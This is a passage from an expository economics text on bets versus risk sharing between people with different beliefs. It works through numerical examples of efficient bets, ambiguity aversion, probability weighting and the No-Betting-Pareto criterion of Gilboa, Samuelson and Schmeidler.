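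| Expected utility after the trade | 2.23732 | 2.23683 |
| Certainty equivalent after the trade | 5.0056 | 5.0034 |

Alice values the trade as much as a sure gain of 0.0056 units, and Bob as much as a sure gain of 0.0034. Bob would refuse if he faced a fee of more than 0.0034 units, or about 0.07 per cent of what he owns. Alice could pay part of his fee, but the trade would still fail if their combined fees exceeded about 0.0090.

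These gains are small partly because Alice and Bob are betting on the state they disagree about least. Alice thinks state 2 is 8 per cent more likely than Bob does, but she thinks state 3 is 20 per cent less likely than he does.

### The efficient bet

Alice and Bob have no further reason to trade when they would exchange units between any two states at the same rate. If Alice holds x_s and Bob holds y_s in state s, this requires

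p_s u′(x_s) / [p_t u′(x_t)] = q_s u′(y_s) / [q_t u′(y_t)]

for every pair of states s and t. With square-root utility, marginal utility is 1/(2√x), so the condition says that (p_s/q_s)√(y_s/x_s) must be the same number in every state.

That number depends on how they divide the gains, so there are many efficient bets. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) traces this point to Borch's work on reinsurance in 1962, which described efficient contracts in terms of weights on the insurers' utilities. Wilson extended the analysis in 1968 to groups whose members may assign different probabilities. If Alice and Bob's utilities have equal weight, the number is 1. Since they have 10 units between them, Alice's amount is then

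x_s = 10p_s² / (p_s² + q_s²).

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability divided by Bob's | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Alice's amount | 5.55 | 5.38 | 3.90 |
| Bob's amount | 4.45 | 4.62 | 6.10 |

Alice's certainty equivalent rises to 5.0290 and Bob's to 5.0225. She gains about five times as much as in the original trade, and he gains between six and seven times as much. Other weights would shift gains between them, but any efficient bet that both accept differs from this one by at most about 0.03 units in each state.

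Almost all of the improvement comes from state 3. If Alice and Bob could bet only on whether state 2 occurs, their largest possible combined gain would be about 0.0095, barely more than the 0.0090 from the original trade. A bet only on whether state 3 occurs could give them about 0.0510, or 99 per cent of the gain from the efficient bet.

Greater risk aversion makes the efficient bet smaller. With logarithmic utility, which implies twice the risk aversion of square-root utility at any level of wealth, Alice would hold about (5.28, 5.19, 4.44). Each transfer and the combined gain would be about half as large.

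The gain depends even more strongly on how much people disagree. If the differences between their probabilities are halved, they expect to gain half as much per unit staked and also stake about half as much, so their gain falls to about a quarter. Suppose Ann and Bill, whose probabilities for expensive oil are 2/3 and 1/3, also had 5 units each and square-root utility. Their efficient bet would give Ann (8, 2) and Bill (2, 8), where the first number is what each has if oil is expensive. Each would value this as much as a sure 5.56 units, a gain of 11 per cent. In the insurance example, A and B agreed about the probabilities and were glad to exchange these same positions for (5, 5).

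### The conditions behind the result

Fees matter most when people disagree only a little. A fixed fee rules out very small bets, because their gains wouldn't cover it, and risk aversion rules out very large ones. Alice and Bob would not bet at all if their combined fixed fee were more than about 0.05 units, or half a per cent of everything they own. A fee charged on each claim can also stop them. They differ by only 3 cents on the value of a claim that pays a dollar in state 2, so they would not trade if a broker charged more than 3 cents per claim.

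Smooth utility matters because it makes people almost risk neutral about small bets. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits this result to Kenneth Arrow and shows that risk neutrality is a good approximation for stakes of hundreds of dollars. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. That person would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so Rabin concludes that the curvature of people's utility functions does not explain why they refuse modest bets.

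He suggests loss aversion instead, meaning that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. This puts a kink in their utility at their current wealth. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, connect such kinks with a risk premium that is proportional to the stake for small stakes. The premium then falls no faster than the expected gain, so making the bet smaller does not make it worth taking.

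A fairly small kink in utility would be enough to stop Alice and Bob from betting. Suppose each gives losses L times as much weight as gains, and utility is otherwise a straight line. Each accepts a bet only if their expected winnings are more than L times their expected losses. Alice's winnings are Bob's losses, so multiplying the two conditions shows that both can hold only if L² is less than the largest value of p_s/q_s times the largest value of q_s/p_s. For Alice and Bob this product is 1.117 × 1.25, or about 1.40, so no bet will attract both if L is 1.2. For Ann and Bill the product is 4, so they will not bet if L is 2 or more. Someone with an L of 2 would be indifferent to an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, which Rabin gives as a gamble that a loss-averse person might refuse.

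People can bet directly on a state only if they can later establish whether it occurred. In *Bargaining over bets*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2009) study people who disagree about a state that no court could verify, so they must bet on something observable that depends on it. In one example, two partners can complete a project only if both work hard, which is worthwhile in only one of two states. They can bet on whether they complete the project, but either can make it fail. If finishing is worth 3 units to one partner, a bet that pays that partner more than 3 extra units for failure will make them stop working. The project would then fail in either state, so the other partner would not agree to the bet. Because each partner can manipulate the outcome, the stakes are limited even when both are risk neutral.

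The proof also assumes that the value of an extra unit to a person depends only on how much they already have, not on the state. Suppose Bill spends so much on fuel that money is worth four times as much to him when oil is expensive. With equal amounts in both states, he would give up two dollars in the cheap-oil state for one in the expensive-oil state, although he thinks cheap oil is twice as likely. Ann would trade at the same rate because of her beliefs, so they have no reason to bet. Someone who saw only their behaviour might wrongly conclude that they agreed about the price of oil.

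Finally, each person's willingness to bet must not change the other's mind. Eliaz and Spiegler explicitly assume that learning the other person's probability would not affect one's own, and they show that this is incompatible with a common prior over the state and both people's opinions. Alice and Bob meet the condition if each knows that the other saw the same report and only measures distance differently. If Alice suspected that Bob had seen a second report, she would have to consider what it contained, and Milgrom and Stokey's argument could apply again.

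### Disagreement that does not lead to bets

Billot and colleagues take the rarity of bets as evidence against the model in which a person assigns a single probability to each state. They instead model people as averse to ambiguity, meaning that each person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each position by the least favourable one.

Someone who puts the probability of state 2 between 0.36 and 0.41 will neither buy nor sell a claim to one unit in that state at prices between those two numbers. They will pay at most 0.36, because the claim might be worth no more than that, and they will not sell for less than 0.41, because it might cost them that much. Someone with a single probability of 0.38 would buy just below 0.38 and sell just above it.

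Their theorem, whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2000, applies to any number of risk-averse people when there is no aggregate uncertainty. If at least one distribution belongs to everyone's set, the efficient allocations are exactly those that fully insure everyone. If no distribution is common to all the sets, any full-insurance allocation that gives everyone something is inefficient.

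The first part follows from the averaging argument for people with identical beliefs, with the averages taken under a shared distribution. The argument still works because a person's least favourable evaluation of a risky allocation cannot exceed their expected utility under that distribution. If the sets share no distribution, a separation theorem like Samet's gives transfers that add up to zero, and each person in some group expects to gain from them under every distribution in their own set. The first-order argument then shows that everyone in the group will accept a small enough multiple of these transfers.

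Alice and Bob, for example, each chose one of the two models in the panel's report. If they instead kept both and judged each bet by the less favourable one, they would have identical sets of distributions and would not bet. Both would refuse the original trade because Alice would expect to lose 0.00625 units under model 1 and Bob would expect to lose 0.00845 under model 2. Their sets would not have to be identical to prevent a bet. If each started from their present posterior but allowed every probability to be up to 3.25 percentage points higher or lower, both sets would include the distribution halfway between their posteriors, and they would stay at (5, 5, 5).

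With three or more people, a bet may be possible even if no two of them would bet with each other. Suppose there are three states, and each of three people is sure only that their own favourite state has a probability of at least 0.4. Any two can agree on a distribution such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), but all three cannot, because the probabilities would sum to at least 1.2. They can agree that when a state occurs, the person who favours it receives one cent from each of the others. Each then expects to gain at least 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 cents.

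Other models of ambiguity lead to similar results. Under Truman Bewley's rule, people leave their current position only if the alternative is better under every distribution in their set. Billot and colleagues note that someone starting from a safe position would accept the same bets under this rule as under their own rule. In *Sharing beliefs and the absence of betting* (2002), Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues obtain a matching result for large economies in which people use Choquet expected utility, where the weights on events need not add up like probabilities. Some models let people take some distributions more seriously than others. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), the work of Rigotti and colleagues implies that full insurance is efficient in such models exactly when people's sets of most plausible distributions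 overlap.

When people disagree as little as Alice and Bob do, modest fees or slight loss aversion would also keep them from betting, so the rarity of bets is weak evidence for ambiguity aversion. Fees are a less convincing explanation for people like Ann and Bill, who would each gain 11 per cent, but they might be loss averse, unable to verify the outcome, or worried that the other knows more. The absence of a bet does not show which of these reasons applies, or whether the two people disagree at all.

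### Bets between people who agree

The reverse can also happen, as in the model of Beissner and colleagues, where one person distorts probabilities that everyone accepts. This person follows rank-dependent utility, which applies a weighting function T to the probability of doing at least as well as each possible outcome. One common choice is

T(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

which leaves probabilities unchanged when α is 1 and exaggerates the chances of both the best and worst outcomes when α is below 1.

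Suppose α is 0.8 and a ticket pays one dollar with probability 1 per cent. T(0.01) is about 0.034, so a fully insured person with this weighting function will pay up to about 3.4 cents per ticket for a small number of tickets. The first-order argument is the same as before, with a decision weight of 0.034 in place of the probability. An expected-utility maximiser will sell a small number at any price above one cent, so both want to trade at prices between 1 and 3.4 cents even though they agree about the odds.

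Beissner and colleagues work out the efficient allocations for any number of expected-utility maximisers and one person who distorts probabilities. In their three-person example with α = 0.8, everyone receives a fixed amount about 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the person who distorts probabilities receives more and the other two receive less. Lowering α further makes the distortion stronger but the risky event rarer. If α is above 1, this person instead accepts a small chance of a large loss in return for a steady payment from the others. If the weighting function is convex, good outcomes never get more weight than their probabilities, and the efficient allocations are again the fully insured ones.

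A decision weight depends on which side of the bet a person takes, so it is not a belief, although the paper describes probability weighting as a source of differences in belief. For a buyer of the ticket, the 1 per cent event is the best outcome and has a weight of 0.034. For a seller, it is the worst outcome and has a weight of 1 − T(0.99), or about 0.025. At a price of 3 cents, the same person would be willing either to buy a few tickets or to sell a few. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the chance was 3.4 per cent would buy at that price but would never sell.

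## How Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler separate bets from risk sharing

Alice and Bob's trade after the panel's report seems unlike an insurance contract, but a rule that separates the two is hard to state. A rule against all trade between people who disagree would exclude most insurance, since an insurer and a customer rarely make exactly the same estimate of a risk. Gilboa and colleagues instead consider whether the trade depends on the disagreement. Under their 2014 criterion, a trade that everyone wants counts as beneficial if some shared set of beliefs would also lead them all to want it.

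### Three examples

The first two of their examples are the trade in fruit and the bet on the oil price. In both, we can write the two people's utilities as

U_A = ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂ and U_B = ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂,

and each person starts with one unit of x₁ and one of x₂. In the fruit example, x₁ is apples and x₂ is bananas. In the oil example, x₁ is dollars if oil is expensive and x₂ is dollars if it is not. In a competitive market the two goods exchange one for one, A ends up with all of the first and B with all of the second, and each person's utility rises from 1 to 4/3. Any theorem about the efficiency of markets that covers one example also covers the other.

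The difference in meaning is clearest when A's weights are 1 and 0 and B's are 0 and 1. Alice, the fruit trader, then gets nothing from bananas and Bob gets nothing from apples, so both gain by swapping. Ann, however, is certain that oil will be expensive, and Bill is certain that it will not. In a year one of them will turn out to be wrong, whereas no event could show that Alice was wrong about the taste of bananas.

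Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, make the same point with the example of a ring sold for 100 dollars. If the buyer finds the ring beautiful, the two trade because their tastes differ, but if the buyer thinks it can foretell the future and the seller thinks it is useless, they trade only because one of them is mistaken.

In the third example, Agnes has an idea for a company that needs 1 million dollars to start. The company will be worth 10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and is risk neutral, thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he agrees to invest the million in return for half the profit. The table shows how much each gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

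| | Agnes, success | Agnes, failure | Barry, success | Barry, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agnes pays for it herself | 9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Barry pays for it | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | −1 |

Agnes cannot lose from the deal compared with having no company, so she wants it if she thinks success is possible at all. Gayer and colleagues calculate that Barry wants it if he thinks the chance of success is above 1/5.5, or about 18 per cent. Agnes and Barry disagree widely, but both would still want the deal if they shared any estimate above 18 per cent, including either of their own.

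This example combines risk sharing with production. Gilboa and colleagues present it as risk sharing, with Agnes holding a risky asset and passing some of the risk to Barry. Their description fits if Agnes would otherwise pay for the company herself, because the deal then only divides the same 9 million profit or 1 million loss differently. But she has refused to do that, so without Barry there would probably be no company. Compared with having no company, the deal moves both of them from safe positions to risky ones, and both benefit because it also creates the company.

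### The definitions

Let g be the allocation people have now and f the one they would have after a trade. Gilboa and colleagues define five terms:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Involved person | Someone who is not indifferent between f and g in every state |
| Improvement | At least one person is involved, and everyone involved strictly prefers f to g under their own beliefs |
| Feasible improvement | An improvement that gives the people involved no more in total than g does in any state |
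| Bet | A feasible improvement in which each person involved starts with the same amount in every state |
| No-Betting-Pareto dominance | f is an improvement on g, and some probability distribution p₀ would give everyone involved a higher expected utility from f than from g |

Whether someone is involved depends on their utility function, not on their beliefs. Someone whose holdings change only in a state they consider impossible is still involved. That person is indifferent, so the trade is not an improvement.

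The definition of a bet assumes a single good, such as money, that everyone wants more of. It also assumes that utility is differentiable and that nobody prefers risk. Gilboa and colleagues think of a bet as a transfer that does not come from differences in taste, production or risk sharing. Having only one good rules out differences in taste. The feasibility requirement rules out production, which is why Agnes and Barry's deal is not a bet even though they may both start from safe positions. Starting from full insurance rules out risk sharing, because people who are fully insured have no risk to share.

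With several goods, this definition would be too broad. The fruit traders start with the same fruit in every state and only reallocate it, so their swap would count as a bet. In the 2012 version of the paper, Gilboa and colleagues suggest also requiring the starting allocation to be Pareto efficient within each state, so that people have already made all such swaps.

A bet is defined by where people start, what they do with their resources and whether they all want to do it, without reference to disagreement. The dominance test applies from any starting point. It requires that some single distribution p₀ would make everyone involved want the trade if they all believed it, though nobody has to believe it. If people already agree, their actual belief can serve as p₀, so every improvement passes the test.

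The test only removes cases in which one allocation dominates another, so more allocations are undominated. The first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets lead to efficient allocations, therefore still holds. But the second welfare theorem fails, because markets can no longer reach every efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution. For example, Ann and Bill's safe dollars are now undominated, but they would trade if a market in oil bets opened.

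### Why no bet passes the test

Suppose a bet passed the test with shared belief p₀. If everyone involved held p₀, they would all strictly prefer the bet to full insurance. The earlier argument about people with identical beliefs rules this out. Nobody prefers risk, so each person's average under p₀ would have to rise, but these averages can't all rise because a bet never increases the total in any state.

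*Inertial Updating with General Information* applies the 2014 terminology to Alice and Bob's trade. The trade meets the definition of a bet because both start with 5 units in every state, their total stays at 10, and both want to trade. It must therefore fail the test. Alice in effect pays about 0.388 per unit for a claim on state 2, so her average gain is positive only if that state's probability is higher than this, and Bob's only if it is lower. No single probability gives both of them a positive average gain.

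Both are risk averse, which makes their requirements stricter. With square-root utility, Alice wants the trade only if the probability of state 2 is above about 0.394, and Bob only if it is below about 0.382. Alice's probability of 0.405 and Bob's of 0.375 meet these conditions, but no single probability can meet both. If they agreed on a probability between 0.382 and 0.394, neither would want to trade.

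### A trade that passes despite disagreement

For comparison, take the two people from the insurance example. A holds 8 units in state 1 and 2 in state 2, while B holds 2 and 8. Both have square-root utility, but this time A gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and B gives it 0.5. They agree that A will give B two units in state 1 and receive two in state 2, which leaves A with (6, 4) and B with (4, 6).

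| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility before | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| Expected utility after | 2.18 | 2.22 |
| Probabilities of state 1 at which the person wants the trade | Below 0.607 | Above 0.393 |

Both people want the trade, and both would still want it if they agreed on any probability between 0.393 and 0.607, so (6, 4) and (4, 6) No-Betting-Pareto dominate the starting allocation. That range includes each person's actual belief.

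The disagreement still affects how much they value the trade. A gives up units in a state that A considers less likely, so A expects to gain 0.4 units on average and also reduces its risk. B expects no change on average and gains only from the lower risk. If A came to share B's view, A would no longer expect the extra 0.4 units but would still want to trade. A trade can therefore pass the test even if disagreement makes it more attractive, as long as it would be worthwhile without the disagreement.

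An observer can also apply the test without knowing that A's probability is 0.4 and B's is 0.5. The two utility functions and the amounts before and after the trade are enough to work out the last row of the table. People's actual beliefs affect only whether they want the trade, and people show that they want it by agreeing to it.

### Towards the diagonal and away from it

In the box diagram, two people with identical risk-averse utility functions face two states and no aggregate uncertainty, and A starts at (8, 2). Gilboa and colleagues consider trades that leave A with at least as much in state 1 as in state 2. They prove that such a trade meets the shared-belief requirement if it lowers A's amount in state 1 and raises it in state 2, which moves both people towards the full-insurance diagonal. They also prove that a trade in the opposite direction, which moves both people away from the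 diagonal, fails the requirement.

To see why moving towards the diagonal works, suppose A goes from (8, 2) to (6, 3), so that B goes from (2, 8) to (4, 7). A gives up two units in state 1 for one in state 2. If both thought that state 1 had a probability of 1/3, A's average would stay at 4 and B's at 6. Both people's amounts would vary less, so both would prefer the trade. For any move towards the diagonal, we can use the rate at which they exchange units to find a probability that leaves both averages unchanged.

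Moving away from the diagonal makes both people's amounts vary more. Each would accept this only for a higher average, but if they hold the same belief, their averages cannot both rise, because the total is fixed.

The table shows the test applied to Ann, who thinks oil will be expensive with probability 2/3, and Bill, who puts the probability at 1/3. As in the earlier example, they have 10 units between them and square-root utility. The table lists the amounts Ann gets when oil is expensive and when it is not, and Bill gets the rest.

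| Trade | Do both want it? | Shared beliefs that would justify it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) to (6, 4) | Yes | None | No |
| (6, 4) to (8, 2) | Yes | None | No |
| (9, 1) to (8, 2) | Yes | 0.29 to 0.71 | Yes |
| (8, 2) to (5, 5) | No | 0.42 to 0.58 | No |

The first trade is a bet. The second adds to that bet but is not itself a bet under the 2014 definition, because Ann and Bill are no longer fully insured when they make it. It still fails the test. In the third row, they have already bet more than they themselves think sensible, and a trade that undoes the excess passes the test. The last trade would make them fully insured again, and there are shared beliefs under which both would favour it, but neither wants it given their actual beliefs.

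No allocation dominates (8, 2), (5, 5) or (6, 4). In general, the undominated allocations fill the area between the diagonal and the curve of efficient allocations. People who start outside this area can gain by sharing risk until they reach it. Inside it, the criterion favours neither more speculation nor less, so where people end up depends partly on where they began.

### Trades that combine insurance with a bet

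Trades that cross the diagonal are less straightforward. Suppose A and B start from (8, 2) and (2, 8) again, but A gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and B gives it 0.6. In a single trade, A gives B four units in state 1 and gets four units in state 2, which leaves A with (4, 6) and B with (6, 4). Both want this trade. It passes the test because both would still want it if they thought the states equally likely, as 6 and 4 vary less than 8 and 2.

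Now suppose they make the same trade in two steps. They first exchange three units and reach (5, 5), and this exchange passes. Exchanging one more unit would take them to the same final allocation as before, but this second exchange is a bet and fails. The bet is therefore acceptable only as part of the larger insurance contract. For one-for-one exchanges in this example, a trade across the diagonal passes exactly when it ends closer to the diagonal than it began.

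The opposite can also happen, with two trades that pass separately but fail in combination. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two people, each certain of a different state. The numbers are utilities:

| Allocation | Person 1, state 1 | Person 1, state 2 | Person 2, state 1 | Person 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| f | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Person 1 is certain of state 1 and person 2 of state 2, so both prefer h to g and f to h. A shared probability of state 1 between 1/3 and 2/5 would justify moving from g to h, and one between 3/5 and 2/3 would justify moving from h to f. But no shared probability justifies moving directly from g to f, because it would have to be above 1/2 for person 1 to gain and below 1/2 for person 2 to gain. No-Betting-Pareto dominance is therefore not transitive. A series of such moves still can't return to its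 starting point, since each step must make everyone involved better off by their own beliefs.

Even so, people who can only reallocate what they have cannot disguise a bet as a series of acceptable trades. They start from full insurance, so the first step would itself be a bet, and no bet is acceptable. If resources were no constraint, they could break any improvement into such a series. Each step would give one person their final position and everyone else a tiny gain in every state, so that person's belief would justify the step for everyone.

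### Mixtures of the people involved

With many people and states, there is no obvious diagonal to move towards. Gilboa and colleagues' first theorem gives a general condition that is equivalent to having a shared belief. Each person involved gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and these weights are used to average the people's utilities in each state. A shared belief exists exactly when, for every choice of weights, the trade raises this average in at least one state.

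These are the changes in utility from the trade that took A from (8, 2) to (6, 4), and from Alice and Bob's bet:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.379 | +0.586 |
| B | +0.586 | −0.379 |

| | State 2 | State 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | +0.0661 | −0.0429 |
| Bob | −0.0681 | +0.0421 |
| Half Alice, half Bob | −0.0010 | −0.0004 |

The weighted average of A's and B's gains is positive in state 1 if A's weight is below 0.607, and positive in state 2 if A's weight is above 0.393. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so some shared belief justifies the trade. The equally weighted average of Alice's and Bob's gains is negative in every state, so no shared belief can justify their bet.

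Gilboa and colleagues interpret the mixture in two ways, both of which go back to Harsanyi. It may represent a society that takes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, or a person who does not yet know which member they will be and treats the weights as probabilities. Under either interpretation, the theorem requires that there be some state in which the trade would leave that society or person better off.

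The proof uses a two-player game in which the first player chooses a state and the second chooses one of the people involved. The first player's payoff is that person's change in utility in that state, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that amount. Either player may choose at random.

A shared belief is a way of randomising over states that gives the first player a positive average payment whichever person the second player chooses. By the minimax theorem, the highest average the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average the second player can hold them to. The first player can therefore guarantee a positive average exactly when no mixture of people holds that average to zero or less. Against a known mixture, the first player does best by choosing the state with the highest payment. So a shared belief exists exactly when every mixture has a positive average payment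 in some state.

This argument also holds without risk aversion, with more than one good, and when people have different utility functions. Finding the first player's best strategy is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for complicated trades. For Alice and Bob, the best strategy gives state 2 a probability of about 0.388, and each still loses about 0.0006 in expected utility.

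The theorem also leads to another proof that no bet passes, but the weights must be chosen carefully. In the February 2014 version of the paper, Gilboa and colleagues weight everyone equally and conclude that average utility cannot rise if the total amount does not, which is not true in general. For example, suppose two people with square-root utility have 9 units and 1 unit for certain. Transferring a unit from the richer to the poorer raises the sum of their utilities from 4 to about 4.24.

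Let gᵢ be the sure amount a person starts with and fᵢ the amount they end with in some state. The proof works if each person's weight is proportional to 1/uᵢ′(gᵢ), the inverse of their marginal utility at the start. Because utility is concave, uᵢ(fᵢ) − uᵢ(gᵢ) is at most uᵢ′(gᵢ)(fᵢ − gᵢ). The weights cancel the marginal utilities, so in each state the weighted average of utilities rises by at most a positive constant times the change in the total amount, which is never positive. Equal weights work for Alice and Bob because they have the same utility function and start with the same amount. The first proof doesn't depend on choosing these weights because it uses only averages under p₀.

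### What a bookmaker could infer from a trade

The test excludes all bets, but also some trades that are not bets under the definition, such as Ann and Bill's move from (6, 4) to (8, 2). The second theorem connects these trades to bets. If everyone involved wants a trade that no shared belief can justify, an observer who knows only their utility functions and the proposed trade can design a bet that at least some of them would accept if they were fully insured.

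An observer can work out from Ann and Bill's move, for example, that Ann's probability of expensive oil must be above 0.607 and Bill's must be below 0.393. If the two later become fully insured, a bookmaker can offer Ann a contract that pays her one unit if oil is expensive and costs her one unit if it is not, and offer Bill the opposite contract. Each expects to gain more than 0.21 units, so the bookmaker can charge each of them a fee of 0.1. The two contracts cancel out, and the bookmaker keeps 0.2 units whatever the price of oil. Ann and Bill are risk averse, so the bookmaker may have to scale down the contracts and fees before they accept.

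The observer learns much less when A and B move from (8, 2) and (2, 8) to (6, 4) and (4, 6). Their willingness to trade shows only that A's probability for state 1 is below 0.607 and B's is above 0.393. They might both think state 1 has probability 1/2, in which case they would refuse any bet. They do disagree, and a bookmaker who already knew how their beliefs differed could take advantage of it, but he could not discover the disagreement from this trade.

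The theorem states this in terms of transfers dᵢ(s), the amounts each person receives or pays in each state, which add up to zero. No shared belief exists for the trade from g to f if and only if there are transfers with the following property. For any full-insurance allocation in the interior of the permitted range of wealth, and any beliefs under which everyone involved prefers f to g, adding α times the transfers to the allocation is a bet for some positive number α. The size of the bet, α, may depend on people's beliefs, but the transfers do not.

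This result goes further than the familiar one that fully insured people with different beliefs will bet. To use the familiar result, a bookmaker would have to know who disagreed and about what. Here the same transfers work for all the beliefs that could have made people want the original trade.

One direction of the proof is short. If a shared belief exists, everyone might actually hold it, and fully insured people who agree do not bet. For the other direction, each person's willingness to trade limits their belief to a set of distributions. If no shared belief exists, these sets have no member in common, and a separation theorem from Billot and colleagues' work gives transfers from which each person expects to gain.

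The theorem of Billot and colleagues requires sets that include their boundaries, but strict preferences give sets that do not. Gilboa and colleagues start with slightly smaller sets, the beliefs under which a person gains at least some minimum amount, and let that minimum shrink towards zero. Some people might only break even in the limit, so the proof uses transfers that involve as few people as possible and shows that all of them strictly gain. If the transfers are scaled down enough, these people will want them despite being risk averse.

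The bookmaker's bet need not involve everyone. A broker who received a fee in every state for arranging Ann and Bill's trade would favour it whatever they believed about oil, so a bookmaker could learn nothing about the broker's beliefs from the broker's consent. The bet is also not always a scaled-down copy of the original trade. When there are many states, someone may accept a risk because it falls in states where they are already rich, but refuse the same risk when fully insured.

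In their 2012 version, Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an imaginary market maker who approves only trades that have a shared belief. Some traders appeal against a refusal, saying that they hold risky positions and only want to share the risk. The market maker replies that their interest in this trade shows they would go on betting even if they were fully insured, and so suspects that the trade already contains a good deal of betting. The reply establishes that insurance alone could not explain why everyone wants the trade, though the trade may still provide some insurance.

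### People who already carry other risks

Hardly anyone is fully insured against everything. Two people who bet on a football match may also face unrelated risks to their jobs, investments and health. Their wealth then varies across complete states of the world even before they bet, so their wager is not a bet under the 2014 definition, and the proof that bets fail the test does not apply to it.

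Gilboa and colleagues suggest dividing each state into s₁, which describes everything that affects people's existing wealth, and s₂, which describes the match. They allow only beliefs that treat the two as independent, so each combination has probability p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂). The earlier proof then works again. Replacing each person's winnings with their average under p₂ would make nobody worse off, whatever happened to the rest of their wealth. For everyone to gain from the bet, each person would therefore need positive average winnings under p₂, which is impossible because the winnings add up to at most zero.

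Without the restriction, bets on football could pass the test. Suppose A has 8 units if share prices rise and 2 if they fall, while B has 2 if they rise and 8 if they fall. A thinks the home team has a 60 per cent chance of winning, B thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, and A bets B one unit that it will win. Both consider the match irrelevant to share prices. But if both believed that prices were equally likely to rise or fall, and that the home team would win exactly when they fell, A would expect to end with 7 or 3 units instead of 8 or 2, and B with 3 or 7 instead of 2 or 8. Both would then want the bet as insurance against changes in share prices.

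The restriction to independent beliefs removes this strange justification, but somebody has to decide when it applies. It is easy to accept that a football match and share prices are independent. The same assumption would be wrong for an airline's contracts on the price of oil, because that price affects what the airline already earns, so a contract that looks like a wager may well be insurance.

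### People who do not maximise expected utility

The proof that no bet passes also relies on expected utility theory. In the lottery-ticket example based on Beissner and colleagues' work, two people were willing to trade although they agreed about the odds. If both start fully insured, their trade is a bet by the 2014 definition. But if we judge the trade by the way each person actually evaluates risks, their agreed probability of 1 per cent is a shared belief that justifies it. So without expected utility, a trade can be a bet even when a shared belief justifies it.

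*(No-)Betting Pareto Optima Under Rank-Dependent Utility* considers two people who have the same beliefs but each weight probabilities in their own way. Whether their efficient allocations fully insure them depends only on their two weighting functions, not on how risk averse their utility functions make them. A bet between such people may therefore reflect different attitudes to probabilities rather than any disagreement.

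Ambiguity aversion causes the opposite problem, because the test can reject a trade that involves no disagreement. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original definition may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian. Suppose A and B hold (8, 2) and (2, 8) and care only about average amounts. Both think the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and both judge each position by the least favourable value in that range. Each then values their starting position at 4.4 units, so both would gain from moving to a sure 5. They have identical opinions, and the trade reduces their exposure to a probability neither knows. But under any single probability, one person's average gain is the other's average loss, so the trade fails the 2014 definition, which requires a single shared belief under which both gain.

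## Which beliefs may justify a trade

Under the 2014 test, any probability distribution can serve as the shared belief that justifies a trade, even one that nobody involved would take seriously or that contradicts something they all agree on. Other economists have proposed restricting which beliefs can be used, or requiring that a trade look good under many beliefs instead of one.

### Beliefs that nobody holds

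In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Amy and Bruce disagree about three states and consider a trade that would change their utilities as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bruce's probability | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Amy's gain from the trade | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bruce's gain from the trade | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Amy expects to gain 0.1 and Bruce expects to gain 0.025, so both want the trade. Amy would want it under any belief that makes state 1 more likely than state 3, and Bruce under any belief that makes state 2 more likely than state 1. Both would want it under a single belief such as (0.325, 0.375, 0.3), so the trade passes.

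But any belief that does both must make state 2 more likely than state 3. Amy thinks the two states are equally likely, and Bruce thinks state 3 is more likely. No mixture (weighted average) of their beliefs can therefore justify the trade, so the trade would fail if the shared belief had to be a mixture.

Gilboa and his co-authors rejected this restriction. At least one of Amy and Bruce is wrong, and both may be. If we treat each belief as an estimate of some true distribution, a confidence region around the estimates would usually include distributions that are not mixtures of them. This is a good argument in Amy and Bruce's case, because the belief that justifies their trade gives each state a probability within about 0.06 of the average of theirs.

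It is less convincing for another of their examples, in which Abigail and Bart are risk neutral and each own two units in every state. They can invest everything in a joint project, which returns three units to Abigail and nothing to Bart in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and four units to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest.

If Abigail and Bart are right that state 3 is impossible, the project destroys one of their four units and gives the other three to one person. Yet it passes the 2014 test, because each would expect 7/3 units if all three states were equally likely. Any shared belief that justifies the project must give state 3 a probability above 1/5. Gilboa and his co-authors reply that Abigail and Bart are certain of incompatible things, so a cautious outsider should doubt all their beliefs, including their shared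 belief that state 3 is impossible.

### Adding a convenient state

This reply leads to an objection that Gilboa and colleagues raise themselves. A trade that fails the test can be made to pass by adding a state that everyone involved considers impossible, in which the trade brings them all "eternal bliss". Their preferences stay the same because they give the new state no weight. But they would all want the trade if they were certain of the new state, and that certainty can serve as the shared belief.

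The objection does not apply to bets that only move money between people who are fully insured in every state, including the new one. The proof that no such bet passes still works. The objection is more serious for projects like Abigail and Bart's, because it is easy to imagine some state in which a project makes everyone rich.

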